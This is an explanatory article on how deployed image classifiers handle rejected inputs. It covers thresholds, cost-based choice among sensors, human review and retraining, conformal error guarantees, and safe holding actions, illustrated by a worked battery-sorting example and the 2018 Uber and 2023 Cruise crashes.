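# Handling rejected inputs in deployed vision systems: other sensors, human review and labelling

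## What a rejected input is and what can be done with it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or an object in a picture, to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a leaf to a disease, or a shape on the road to "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Many deployed classifiers can also decline to choose, an ability engineers call a reject option. A rejected input is one for which the system declines to act on its own classification. Someone or something still has to deal with that input. The options range from taking a second picture to waiting weeks for a specialist, and each solves some problems but doesn't help with others.

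A case from 2018 shows what happens without a reject option. PlantVillage, a team building a phone app to diagnose crop diseases, had good results on leaves, but when someone pointed the app at a computer keyboard, it reported a damaged crop. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, the engineer Pete Warden explained that people in computer vision expect this error, because training assumes that every picture shows one of the listed classes, so the classifier has to choose from the list. Warden had seen the same problem at the company Jetpac with AlexNet, a well-known classifier whose 1,000 categories included no label for people. It labelled a dinner plate "toilet seat", and when visitors pointed the demonstration phone at their own faces, it labelled them "oxygen mask" or "seat belt", because most of the training photographs of those objects had faces in them.

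Category lists have grown since then. SpeciesNet, a Google model for wildlife pictures, covers nearly 2,500 animal categories and draws on 65 million labelled images (Birch and Morris, 2026, *Where wild things roam*). A longer list makes such accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### Score, threshold and coverage

For each picture, a typical classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for every class, with the scores adding up to 1, and outputs the class with the highest score. The simplest reject option, described in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), compares the highest class score for input x, written r(x), with a chosen threshold t. If r(x) < t, the system rejects x; otherwise it outputs the top class. With t = 0.65, the system diagnoses a cassava leaf that scores 0.92 for mosaic disease but rejects one that scores 0.48 for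 mosaic disease and 0.45 for brown streak disease.

Wildlife Insights, a platform that sorts pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, used a rule of this kind. It showed no result when the model's confidence was below 65% for a species, or below 95% for a "blank", a picture with no animal in it. The higher threshold for blanks is sensible because anyone who skips the blanks will miss an animal in a picture wrongly labelled as one. The platform later relaxed the species rule so that, below 65%, the model moves up the taxonomy, and a picture too unclear for a species name may still get a broader one.

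The threshold determines the coverage, the share of inputs that the system decides by itself. A higher threshold normally means fewer errors among the accepted inputs and lower coverage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) observes that a system is useless in practice if it answers almost every input but does so badly, or if it answers well but hardly ever. An accuracy figure for a system with a reject option therefore means little without the corresponding coverage.

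The check can also come before the classifier. Warden suggested that PlantVillage train a small gating model to tell leaves from other photographs. If this model finds no plant, the app shows an error message and doesn't run the disease model. Warden was more doubtful about adding an "unknown" class to the classifier. It is hard to know which of the almost limitless non-leaf pictures to include, or how many, and including objects that closely resemble a listed class would lead the model to label some members of that class as unknown.

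Some developers have added the class anyway. TensorFlow, the machine-learning library, publishes a notebook for a cassava classifier with a sixth output, "unknown", which the model should return for almost all pictures of other plants. The accuracy printed in the notebook, 0.88, was measured only on cassava leaves, so it isn't evidence of how the model handles bean leaves or unrelated objects such as keyboards.

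### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and degraded inputs

An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind but fits two or more known classes about equally well. Cassava provides many examples, such as a yellowing leaf that could have either mosaic disease or brown streak. For the field trial in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (2020), researchers picked 50 plants to test PlantVillage's cassava app and deliberately included 15 whose symptoms were not typical of their condition. More training pictures may not help with ambiguous inputs, since, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, classes can overlap because the input lacks the feature that would tell them apart.

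The keyboard is an unfamiliar input, meaning that the training data contains nothing of its kind. No label on the list is right for it, so rejection is the only correct answer.

A degraded input is one spoiled by blur, glare, dirt, darkness or a faulty sensor. An example is a photograph of an ordinary diseased leaf, taken at dusk with a shaking hand. The correct label is among the system's classes, and the system would probably assign it if given a better picture.

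Hendrickx and colleagues use only two types, ambiguity and novelty, and count broken sensors as a source of novelty because a spoiled picture also looks unlike the training data. That grouping is reasonable for designing a detector, but it hides the fact that cleaning the lens may fix a degraded input, which is the most useful thing to know when deciding what to do next. Cleaning won't help if a cassava disease classifier is given a picture of a keyboard, because none of its labels fit.

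A single low score is not enough to identify the cause, but some methods give a hint. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction, which tests each possible label. The method tentatively gives the new image a label, measures how strange the image looks under that label, and computes the fraction of examples that look at least as strange. If the fraction exceeds a chosen level, the method keeps the label. With two classes, the image is ambiguous if the method keeps both labels and probably novel if it keeps neither. The error guarantees assume, roughly, that new images come from the same source as the old ones. An unfamiliar input breaks that assumption, so keeping neither label suggests that the image is novel but does not prove it.

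### Why "uncertain" and "unknown" differ

A low top score indicates uncertainty about which listed class to choose, but the score may carry no information about whether the input belongs to any of those classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. Because it was never trained to recognise dogs, it may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog happens to match the features it uses to separate trucks from cars.

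The way the scores are calculated can make this worse. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes the problem for a classifier that compares an image with the average of each class. The score for a class is exp(−d/2), where d is the distance to that class's average, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. With two classes, an image at distances 1 and 3 gets a score of 0.73 for the nearer class, while an image far from both, at distances 100 and 110, gets 0.99. Only the difference between the distances affects the score, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject the first image and accept the second, even though the second is much further from both classes.

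Measuring an input's distance from the training data directly sometimes works, but it can fail when a new class resembles a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, showed it dogs, and found that a standard distance method barely beat chance. Given one dog and one familiar picture, the method would rank the dog as stranger 53.7% of the time. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so it represented them in the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach addresses the wrong question, and the survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the same point when it says that "uncertain is not unknown". They grant, however, that the approach can do reasonably well on standard benchmarks.

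Looking again or asking a person helps only with inputs the system has rejected, but unfamiliar inputs can get high scores and pass the check.

### Counting the two kinds of mistake

A reject option introduces a new kind of mistake, the false rejection, in which the system rejects an input it would have classified correctly. It may also remove only some of the missed unknowns, which are unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts and labels as something it knows. The invented figures below show both kinds of mistake for 1,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

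| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind, top label right | 800 | 50 (false rejections) | 850 |
| Familiar kind, top label wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar kind | 30 (missed unknowns) | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 85%. The system would have made 150 errors without the reject option and makes 50 with it, so the error rate falls from 15% of all images to about 6% of the accepted ones. The 150 rejected images need some other treatment, although the system would have classified a third of them correctly.

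The operator of a real system sees only the bottom row. A reviewer who checks the 150 rejected images will find the false rejections, but the 30 missed unknowns are among the 850 accepted images, which nobody has a reason to check.

The mix of rejected images also depends on how often unfamiliar things appear. If the detector behaves the same way but only 10 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar, it rejects 95 images, of which 55 are false rejections and 7 are unfamiliar. A reviewer looking for unfamiliar things would then spend most of their time on images of familiar ones.

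### From magnetic ink to the open world

The reject option predates modern computer vision. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow analysed machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart, so Chow wanted the machine to measure the ambiguity and reject when necessary, for instance when the second-best match came too close to the best. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out how errors fall as rejections rise, and noted that the added rejections usually outnumber the errors they prevent, because some characters that would have been read correctly are rejected too. The paper also mentions that rejects go to "rescan or manual inspection".

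Chow's mathematics gives every character in the set a probability of turning up, and the probabilities sum to one. This works for a cheque reader but doesn't allow for a symbol from outside the set. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, addresses open-set recognition, in which classes absent from training appear once the system is in use. Returning the most likely known class is then no longer good enough. The paper gives the example of a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. The classifier labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so it labels a raccoon "dog" too. The paper defines open space risk as the volume of the "dog" region far from any known dog, divided by the volume of the whole "dog" region. Its training method keeps this ratio low along with the ordinary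 errors.

Open-set recognition only marks inputs from unfamiliar classes as "unknown". In open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult described in 2015, people then label the rejected images, and the system uses them to learn new classes and add those classes to its list.

### The responses

Deployed systems mostly respond to rejected inputs in six ways. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary a lot between settings such as cars and hospitals.

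| Response | Causes it can cure | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep the world safe while the input is unresolved | None; it buys time for the others | Starts at once, lasts as long as needed |
| Look again with the same camera | Degraded; ambiguous, if a new view adds detail | Under a second for video, up to a minute for a retaken photograph |
| Use another sensor | Degraded; some ambiguous | Under a second if already fitted, days if someone must book a scan |
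| Ask a person now | Ambiguous and unfamiliar | Seconds to minutes |
| Ask a person later | Ambiguous and unfamiliar, including cases that need an expert | Hours to weeks |
| Label for retraining | Unfamiliar, for future inputs only | Weeks to months |

A holding action is what the system does until the rejected input is resolved, such as slowing a car or telling a farmer not to pull up the plant yet. A second look replaces a bad picture with a better one, which is why apps that photograph bank cards check for blur and ask the user to try again. It does little when the picture shows an object the system wasn't built to recognise, such as a keyboard, because a sharper picture still shows the same object.

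Another sensor helps when it supplies information the first one lacked. Thermal imaging works in the dark, and a different kind of scan may show the feature that separates two similar-looking classes. Another sensor helps less when the object is unfamiliar, but it is still useful. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot identify a strange object in the road, but it can show that the object is solid and how far away it is.

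People know about things outside the classifier's list of classes, so they can help with unfamiliar inputs in a way that a second picture cannot. When the input is degraded, such as a black frame, a person can tell little more from it than the classifier can, unless other information comes with it. Retraining does not help with the current image, and where two classes truly overlap in the picture, more labels of the same kind will not separate them.

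One input may need several of these responses. For example, a farmer might take a slightly blurred photo of a cassava leaf with odd markings. The app withholds a diagnosis, advises leaving the plant alone and asks for a steadier shot. The new photo is sharp, but the scores for mosaic disease and brown streak are still close, so the original input was ambiguous as well as degraded. The app then asks for photos of other leaves from the same plant. Testers of PlantVillage's app checked six leaves per plant, three from the top and three from the bottom. If the diagnosis is still unclear, the app can send the photos over the internet to human experts, a service that *Plant pest surveillance* (2021) describes as an alternative to automatic diagnosis. The expert's answer resolves this case, and the labelled photos can be added to the next training set.

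A driverless car has to overlap these steps. It starts to slow while it collects more camera frames and measures the object with lidar, and it may ask a remote adviser for help before either sensor has identified the object.

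## Choosing a response by cost, deadline and capacity

The standard way to choose a response is to assign a cost to each outcome and pick the response with the lowest expected cost, meaning the average cost over many similar inputs. C. K. Chow worked this out for the simplest case, in which a rejection has the same cost whatever happens to the input afterwards.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. For an image x, let p(x) be the probability of its most likely class. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so the expected cost of answering is

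(1 − p(x)) × 1 + p(x) × 0 = 1 − p(x).

If rejecting an input has cost c, the system should reject it when 1 − p(x) > c, which is the score threshold with t = 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the system answers above 0.8 and rejects below it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value to point out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a system can follow the rule without estimating every probability precisely.

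In money, c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong diagnosis costs a farmer $20 and an expert's opinion costs $2, then c = 0.1 and the app should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. The rule also gives the cost ratio that an existing threshold implies. If Wildlife Insights' scores were accurate probabilities, the 65% threshold it used for species would mean that a wrong name costs about three times as much as a rejection, and the 95% threshold it used for blanks would mean that a missed animal costs twenty times as much as a rejection.

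With two classes, a system should never reject an input if the rejection cost c is at least half the cost of an error. The more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that guessing would be cheaper.

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, but a trained classifier only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to set the threshold from the classifier's measured hit and false-alarm rates. In both cases, the designer tunes the threshold on data instead of setting it to 1 − c.

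### Comparing several responses

A single c hides everything that happens after the rejection. A person who checks the image also makes mistakes, and so does a second sensor, so each response needs its own cost. Where an input is either dangerous or harmless, and a fraction q of the rejected inputs are dangerous, the expected cost of a response is

price + q × (share of dangerous inputs missed) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − q) × (share of harmless inputs flagged) × (cost of a false alarm).

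If waiting costs money, the designer adds the delay multiplied by its cost per second to the cost of each response. The designer then rules out every response that can't finish before the deadline, counting time in the queue, and chooses the cheapest of the rest. A car moving at 15 metres per second towards an object 60 metres away will reach it in four seconds. A remote adviser who needs ten seconds is too slow, however accurate, unless the car brakes first to gain time.

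This comparison gives one response for a whole group of inputs. Learning to defer is a more elaborate version that trains a rule to choose between the model and a person for each input.

### Why class probabilities fail for unfamiliar inputs

The classifier's own scores may be good enough to estimate the formula's q for ambiguous inputs, but not for unfamiliar ones, which can get high scores.

A classifier trained only on bottles and cans must divide its entire score between those two classes. If an object has a probability of 0.09 of being a bottle, 0.01 of being a can and 0.90 of being a disposable vape, even a perfectly trained classifier gives "bottle" a score of 0.90, because a bottle is nine times as likely as a can. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the system accepts that label, although it has a 91% chance of being wrong.

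Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, proved that no fixed threshold on the top score avoids this problem in general. They also derived the rule that would be optimal if unfamiliar inputs can appear. It rejects x when

(1 − a − b) × (1 − p(x)) + b × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > a,

where a reflects the cost of rejecting a familiar input and b the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. The ratio compares how common such an image is among unfamiliar inputs with how common it is among familiar ones. With b = 0 the ratio drops out and Chow's rule is left. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) arrived at the same kind of sum. The difficulty is that nobody knows P_out, since it describes things that the developers haven't seen, so in practice engineers have to substitute some rough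 detection score for the ratio.

High scores on unfamiliar images are common in real data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a classifier on ten kinds of Baltic zooplankton and showed it other organisms, bubbles and fibres. The average top score was 0.71, and 28% of the unfamiliar images scored above 0.90. The classifier tended to assign particular unfamiliar kinds to particular known classes, which could look like a bloom of a species that wasn't there. But when the researchers set a strict threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the system rejected so many familiar organisms that the estimated make-up of the plankton was far off on all three datasets. Error in the final count is what matters to a monitoring programme, and on two of the datasets the researchers reduced it by choosing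 the threshold to minimise it directly. This only works if the samples used for tuning resemble the water the programme later monitors.

A better network doesn't necessarily help. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) replaced an older image encoder with a stronger one on a set of aircraft photographs. The share of familiar aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among unfamiliar aircraft with a top score of at least 0.9, the share it wrongly accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%.

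The practical workaround is for the operator to log rejected inputs whose true identity someone later established, sort them by apparent cause (degraded, ambiguous or unfamiliar) and count how many in each group were dangerous. These frequencies include whatever unfamiliar things have turned up so far, without the classifier having to recognise them. If reviewers can't identify every rejected input, they should pick a random sample within each group, because choosing the interesting ones would inflate q.

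### A worked example: batteries on a waste line

The figures for this example waste plant are invented. A camera over the waste line checks 100,000 items a day and rejects 2,000 of them. In past records, 10% of rejected items were lithium batteries, which can start a fire in the machinery. Letting a battery through costs $50 on average, and removing a good item costs $1. An X-ray scan costs $0.05 per item, finds 90% of batteries and raises a false alarm on 5% of good items. Human review costs $0.40 per item, finds 97% of batteries and wrongly removes 2% of good items.

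Using the X-ray alone costs $0.595 per rejected item: $0.05 for the scan, 0.10 × 0.10 × $50 = $0.50 for missed batteries, and 0.90 × 0.05 × $1 = $0.045 for good items removed. The table gives totals for six options, calculated the same way. For now, we assume that the person is equally good at finding batteries whether or not the X-ray found them.

| Response | Checks | Missed batteries | Good items removed | Cost per rejected item |
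|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 0 | $5.000 | 0 | $5.00 |
| Remove everything | 0 | 0 | $0.900 | $0.90 |
| X-ray all; a person checks only the alarms | $0.104 | $0.635 | $0.001 | $0.740 |
| X-ray only | $0.050 | $0.500 | $0.045 | $0.595 |
| Person only | $0.400 | $0.150 | $0.018 | $0.568 |
| X-ray all; remove the alarms; a person checks the rest | $0.396 | $0.015 | $0.062 | $0.473 |

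Having a person confirm the X-ray alarms is worse here than using the X-ray alone. Two thirds of the alarms are real batteries. A reviewer who checks an alarm may save a good item worth $1, but may also release a battery, which costs $50. The reviewer's time is better spent on the items that the X-ray cleared, even though only about 1.2% of them are batteries.

Without X-ray or reviewers, the plant would have to either let everything through or remove everything. Letting an item through costs 50q on average, and removing it costs 1 − q. These costs are equal when q = 1/51, or about 2%. At 10% batteries (q = 0.1), removing everything is much cheaper.

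A deadline can rule out the cheapest option in the table. Suppose an item reaches the sorting flap two seconds after the camera photographs it, and a person needs ten seconds to review it. The three options that involve a person are then impossible, and the X-ray alone is the best choice, at $0.595. The plant could instead divert rejected items onto a side belt, where they can wait for review. This would lower the cost to $0.473 and save about $244 a day. The side belt is worth building if it costs less than $244 a day to run.

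The ranking also depends on how accurate the X-ray is. *Battery detection of XRay images using transfer learning* (2026) reports a detector that takes 22 milliseconds per image, with a precision of 94%, and cites an earlier one with a precision of 89% and a recall of 81%. Recall is the share of batteries found, so it can go directly into the formula. If recall is 81% instead of 90%, the X-ray alone costs $1.045 per item, which is more than throwing everything away, while removing the items that trigger alarms and sending the rest to a person still costs only $0.490. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it can't replace the false-alarm rate because it depends on how common batteries are on the belt. The invented X-ray has a precision of 67% on this line, although it raises false alarms on only 5% of good items.

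### When both checks miss the same batteries

The $0.473 depends on the person finding 97% of the batteries the X-ray missed. That rate is optimistic because a battery sealed inside a toy may be hard to make out on the X-ray and also hard for a person to spot.

Suppose the person finds every battery that the X-ray finds, but only 70% of those it misses. The person's overall rate is still 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%, so testing the person alone would not reveal the difference. But the cost of removing the alarms and sending the rest to a person rises to $0.608, which is more than the cost of using the person alone ($0.568) and slightly more than that of using the X-ray alone ($0.595).

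The combination beats the person alone only if the person finds at least 78% of the batteries that the X-ray missed. Separate accuracy figures for the two checks don't give this rate, so the plant should measure it before buying both. It can do this by taking batteries that the X-ray is known to miss, mixing them into the items the X-ray clears, and counting how many the person finds.

### When reviewers can take only 500 items a day

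Sending every rejected item to a person takes 2,000 reviews a day, and sending only those that passed the X-ray takes 1,730. If the reviewers can handle 500 a day, neither plan is possible, and the second would add 1,230 items to the backlog every day.

If the X-ray and the reviewer make mistakes independently, the best plan under this limit is to X-ray everything, remove the 270 items that trigger alarms, send 500 of the cleared items to a person and let the other 1,230 through. This costs an average of $0.560 per rejected item. Each review costs $0.40 and saves about $0.54 in other costs, so the plant should hire more reviewers as long as an extra review costs less than $0.54. If the person finds only 70% of what the X-ray missed, reviewing cleared items costs more than it saves. The plant should then send 500 rejected items straight to reviewers and X-ray the other 1,500, at an average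 cost of $0.588 per item.

Grouping by cause does better than either plan. Suppose the log shows that the 200 batteries are spread unevenly across the groups, as in the table below. Suppose again that mistakes are independent, and that accuracy is the same in every group.

| Apparent cause | Items a day | Batteries | Cheapest response | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 400 | 140 (35%) | X-ray; remove the alarms; a person checks the rest | $0.408 |
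| Ambiguous | 1,100 | 55 (5%) | X-ray only | $0.348 |
| Degraded | 500 | 5 (1%) | X-ray; a person checks only the alarms | $0.138 |

The average cost falls to $0.307, and the plan needs only about 290 reviews a day, so the limit of 500 no longer constrains it. Having a person confirm the alarms is the cheapest option for the degraded group because most alarms there are false, although it is a poor choice for the rejected items as a whole. If the two checks tend to miss the same batteries, the best choice for the unfamiliar group becomes removing all 400 items, at $0.65 each.

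Such a table is less certain than it looks because its counts are small. Finding five batteries among one day's 500 degraded items is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%. The break-even rate is 2%, so without an X-ray or reviewers, the plant couldn't tell from one day's count whether to let these items through or remove them. A few weeks of records would be enough to decide, provided the waste stays the same. A fixed daily limit is also a simplification, because rejected items often arrive in surges.

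### Rejection with a guaranteed error rate

The cost comparison deals with rejected inputs, but the designer also needs to know how many errors remain among the accepted ones. A threshold that did well on past images may do worse on new ones. Recent statistical methods limit that risk by setting the threshold on calibration images, which are labelled images kept out of training.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction with two classes and accept an image only if the method keeps exactly one label. The user chooses an overall error level ε. An empty set always counts as an error and a set with both labels never does, so the remaining errors fall on the accepted images. With n images, e empty sets and s single labels, the estimated error rate among accepted images is (nε − e)/s. For example, with 1,000 images, ε = 5%, 20 empty sets and 700 single labels, the estimate is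 30/700, or 4.3%. With no empty sets it would be 50/700, or 7.1%, and a designer who took ε as the error rate among accepted images would underestimate it.

With more classes and an ordinary score threshold, the mathematics is harder, because raising the threshold can increase the error rate by rejecting a correct answer and keeping wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) handles this by measuring how far the chosen threshold moves when one image is left out of the calibration set. If it hardly moves, a small correction is enough. In a test on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy, the correction was 0.006. Accuracy on accepted images was just under 90% without it and just over 90% with it. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still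 give a threshold that is too loose. An older method, Learn-then-Test, limits the chance of this to a chosen level. Set to 10% in the same test, it was much more cautious.

Many engineers skip the correction and choose a threshold that keeps the error on the calibration set within budget. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this approach with 200 calibration examples and an error budget of 5%, and found that the true error rate exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials. It never did so in their simulations when the threshold was based on an exact binomial bound.

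However, the bound needs a lot of data. A system with a true error rate of α gets k answers right in a row with probability (1 − α)^k, and the bound requires this to be below δ/n, where δ is the accepted risk of failure and n is the number of thresholds tried. With δ = 10% and n = 200, certifying an error rate of 10% takes 73 accepted examples even if the system gets them all right, and certifying 5% takes 149. On a real detector of AI-generated pictures, the system could decide only 10% of the images, even with an allowed error rate of 20%.

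All these guarantees require the calibration images and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Zhou and Wang deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating on some simulated groups and testing on others. The certified thresholds then went over budget in 9% to 30% of trials, depending on the method and budget, when the allowed rate was 10%. With the AI-generated pictures, the result depended almost entirely on which image generators were missing from calibration. At a budget of 20%, the exact bound failed every time the test included all three of the hardest generators, and never when it included at most one. In the simulations, applying the strictest threshold needed by any single group mostly fixed the problem, but at a budget of 10% it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

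*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) comes closest to the cost comparison. Its method simultaneously guarantees a maximum error rate on accepted inputs, a minimum coverage, and a minimum net value, which is the value of the accepted answers minus a fixed cost for each rejection. If no threshold meets the error and coverage targets, the method reports that instead of returning one. It assumes independent images from an unchanging source and a rejection cost known in advance, so the waste plant would first have to work out its cheapest response and enter that cost.

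*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) extends the guarantee to unseen classes by letting the set of possible labels include a "joker" that stands for any new class. This often makes the sets larger than they need to be, so a system that accepts only single labels rejects more inputs. Past data must also remain a fair guide to how often new classes appear. A plant that calibrated in spring would lose the guarantee if a new kind of vape became popular in summer, and would have to measure again how often batteries appear.

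## Holding safely and looking again with the same camera

The designer has to choose a holding action in advance, because the system starts it before anyone knows what the rejected input shows. Common holding actions are listed below.

| Holding action | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with caution | A farm robot passes an odd shape in the next row at half speed | The shape moves into its path |
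| Slow | A car eases off while it collects more frames | Traffic behind doesn't expect it |
| Stop | A conveyor halts | The stopped machine blocks others |
| Refuse service | An app gives no diagnosis | The user guesses instead |
| Treat as hazardous | A waste plant removes the item as if it were a battery | Good items are lost |
| Pass to a manual process | A passport gate sends the traveller to a desk | Nobody is at the desk |

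### Time limits and defaults

Most holding actions are only safe for a while. For example, the car from the previous section is moving at 15 metres per second with an unidentified object 60 metres ahead. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. It can continue at its current speed for 37.5 metres, or 2.5 seconds, before it has to start braking.

Slowing down early extends this limit. If the car immediately brakes to 4 metres per second, which takes 2.2 seconds, it can then roll for another 9.4 seconds before the final stop. This raises the limit from 2.5 seconds to 11.6, long enough for a remote adviser who needs ten seconds to answer.

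The system also needs a default action for when no answer comes, and that action must be safe without further information. The car should finish braking. If rejected items fill the waste plant's side belt before a reviewer gets to them, the plant should remove the overflow, which costs far less on average than letting it through. If a crop app's expert hasn't replied after a few days, the app should tell the farmer and suggest someone else to ask.

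### The minimal risk condition

For driverless vehicles, the holding action should end in a state called the minimal risk condition. The engineering society SAE defines it in its vocabulary for driving automation as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) quotes Arizona's 2018 rules, which similarly define it as a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, that the vehicle reaches after its automated driving system fails.

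A rejected input is not a failure in Arizona's sense, because the cameras and computers may all be working and the only problem is that one object has no reliable label. Rules that respond to faults can miss this case. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' malfunctions in five levels. These appear in a report by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released with parts blacked out. At the first level, the car finishes its shift. At the second, it completes the trip under stricter limits and returns for repair. At the third, it pulls over. At the fourth, it slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and at the fifth, it stops quickly in its lane. The levels depend on how much driving ability the car has left, so an unidentified object in front of a working car doesn't trigger any of them,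 and the designer has to write separate rules for it.

### Tempe, 2018: an unknown object that the software assumed would stay still

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB, the software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", its label for unknown objects. It predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions.

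| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 44.3 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 44.6 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 44.8 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 44.8 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | 44.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 44.6 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 44.6 |
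| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 43.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 40.5 |

The pedestrian was crossing the road the whole time, but the software never predicted this. After each change of class it had only one position, which isn't enough to show which way something is moving. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

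The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do after detecting an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

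This was a holding action with a time limit and a bad default. Even braking late would have helped. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared (the software's maximum) from 1.2 seconds before impact, with the quicker onset that Uber later allowed, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores brake delays.

Uber suppressed braking because it feared false alarms, and sudden stops do carry a risk. In the 18 months before the crash, its self-driving test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures don't show how many of the 25 followed a false alarm. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about braking at 45 mph.

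The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator, who was looking at a phone, rather than on the software, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. But Uber's simulation suggests that better software would have been enough to prevent the crash. A version from September 2018 kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. In a replay of the crash, it identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because the new version also classified the pedestrian correctly, the replay doesn't show how much each change contributed.

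Uber's software had a reject option, the "other" label, but it handled objects with that label wrongly. An unidentified object is still an obstacle, and the car can measure its position and speed without knowing what it is. The software should track the object through every change of label and, if it has no history for the object, allow for movement in any direction.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

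Cruise's software was more careful with unknown objects. After a collision, it treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a pedestrian. The crash on 2 October 2023 had a different cause.

A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with no one inside. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

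Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The lidar sensors had a poor view of a person lying so close to the car, and the collision software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side. After a frontal impact of this kind, the software would have stopped the car and kept it there, but after a side impact it pulled over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but it moved anyway because the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map.

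The car eventually stopped because the pedestrian's body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistance staff, who advise driverless cars, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

Koopman argues that a car shouldn't move after hitting something until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified. Although Cruise was paying for its report, Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once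 every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said the car would have stayed where it was with the update.

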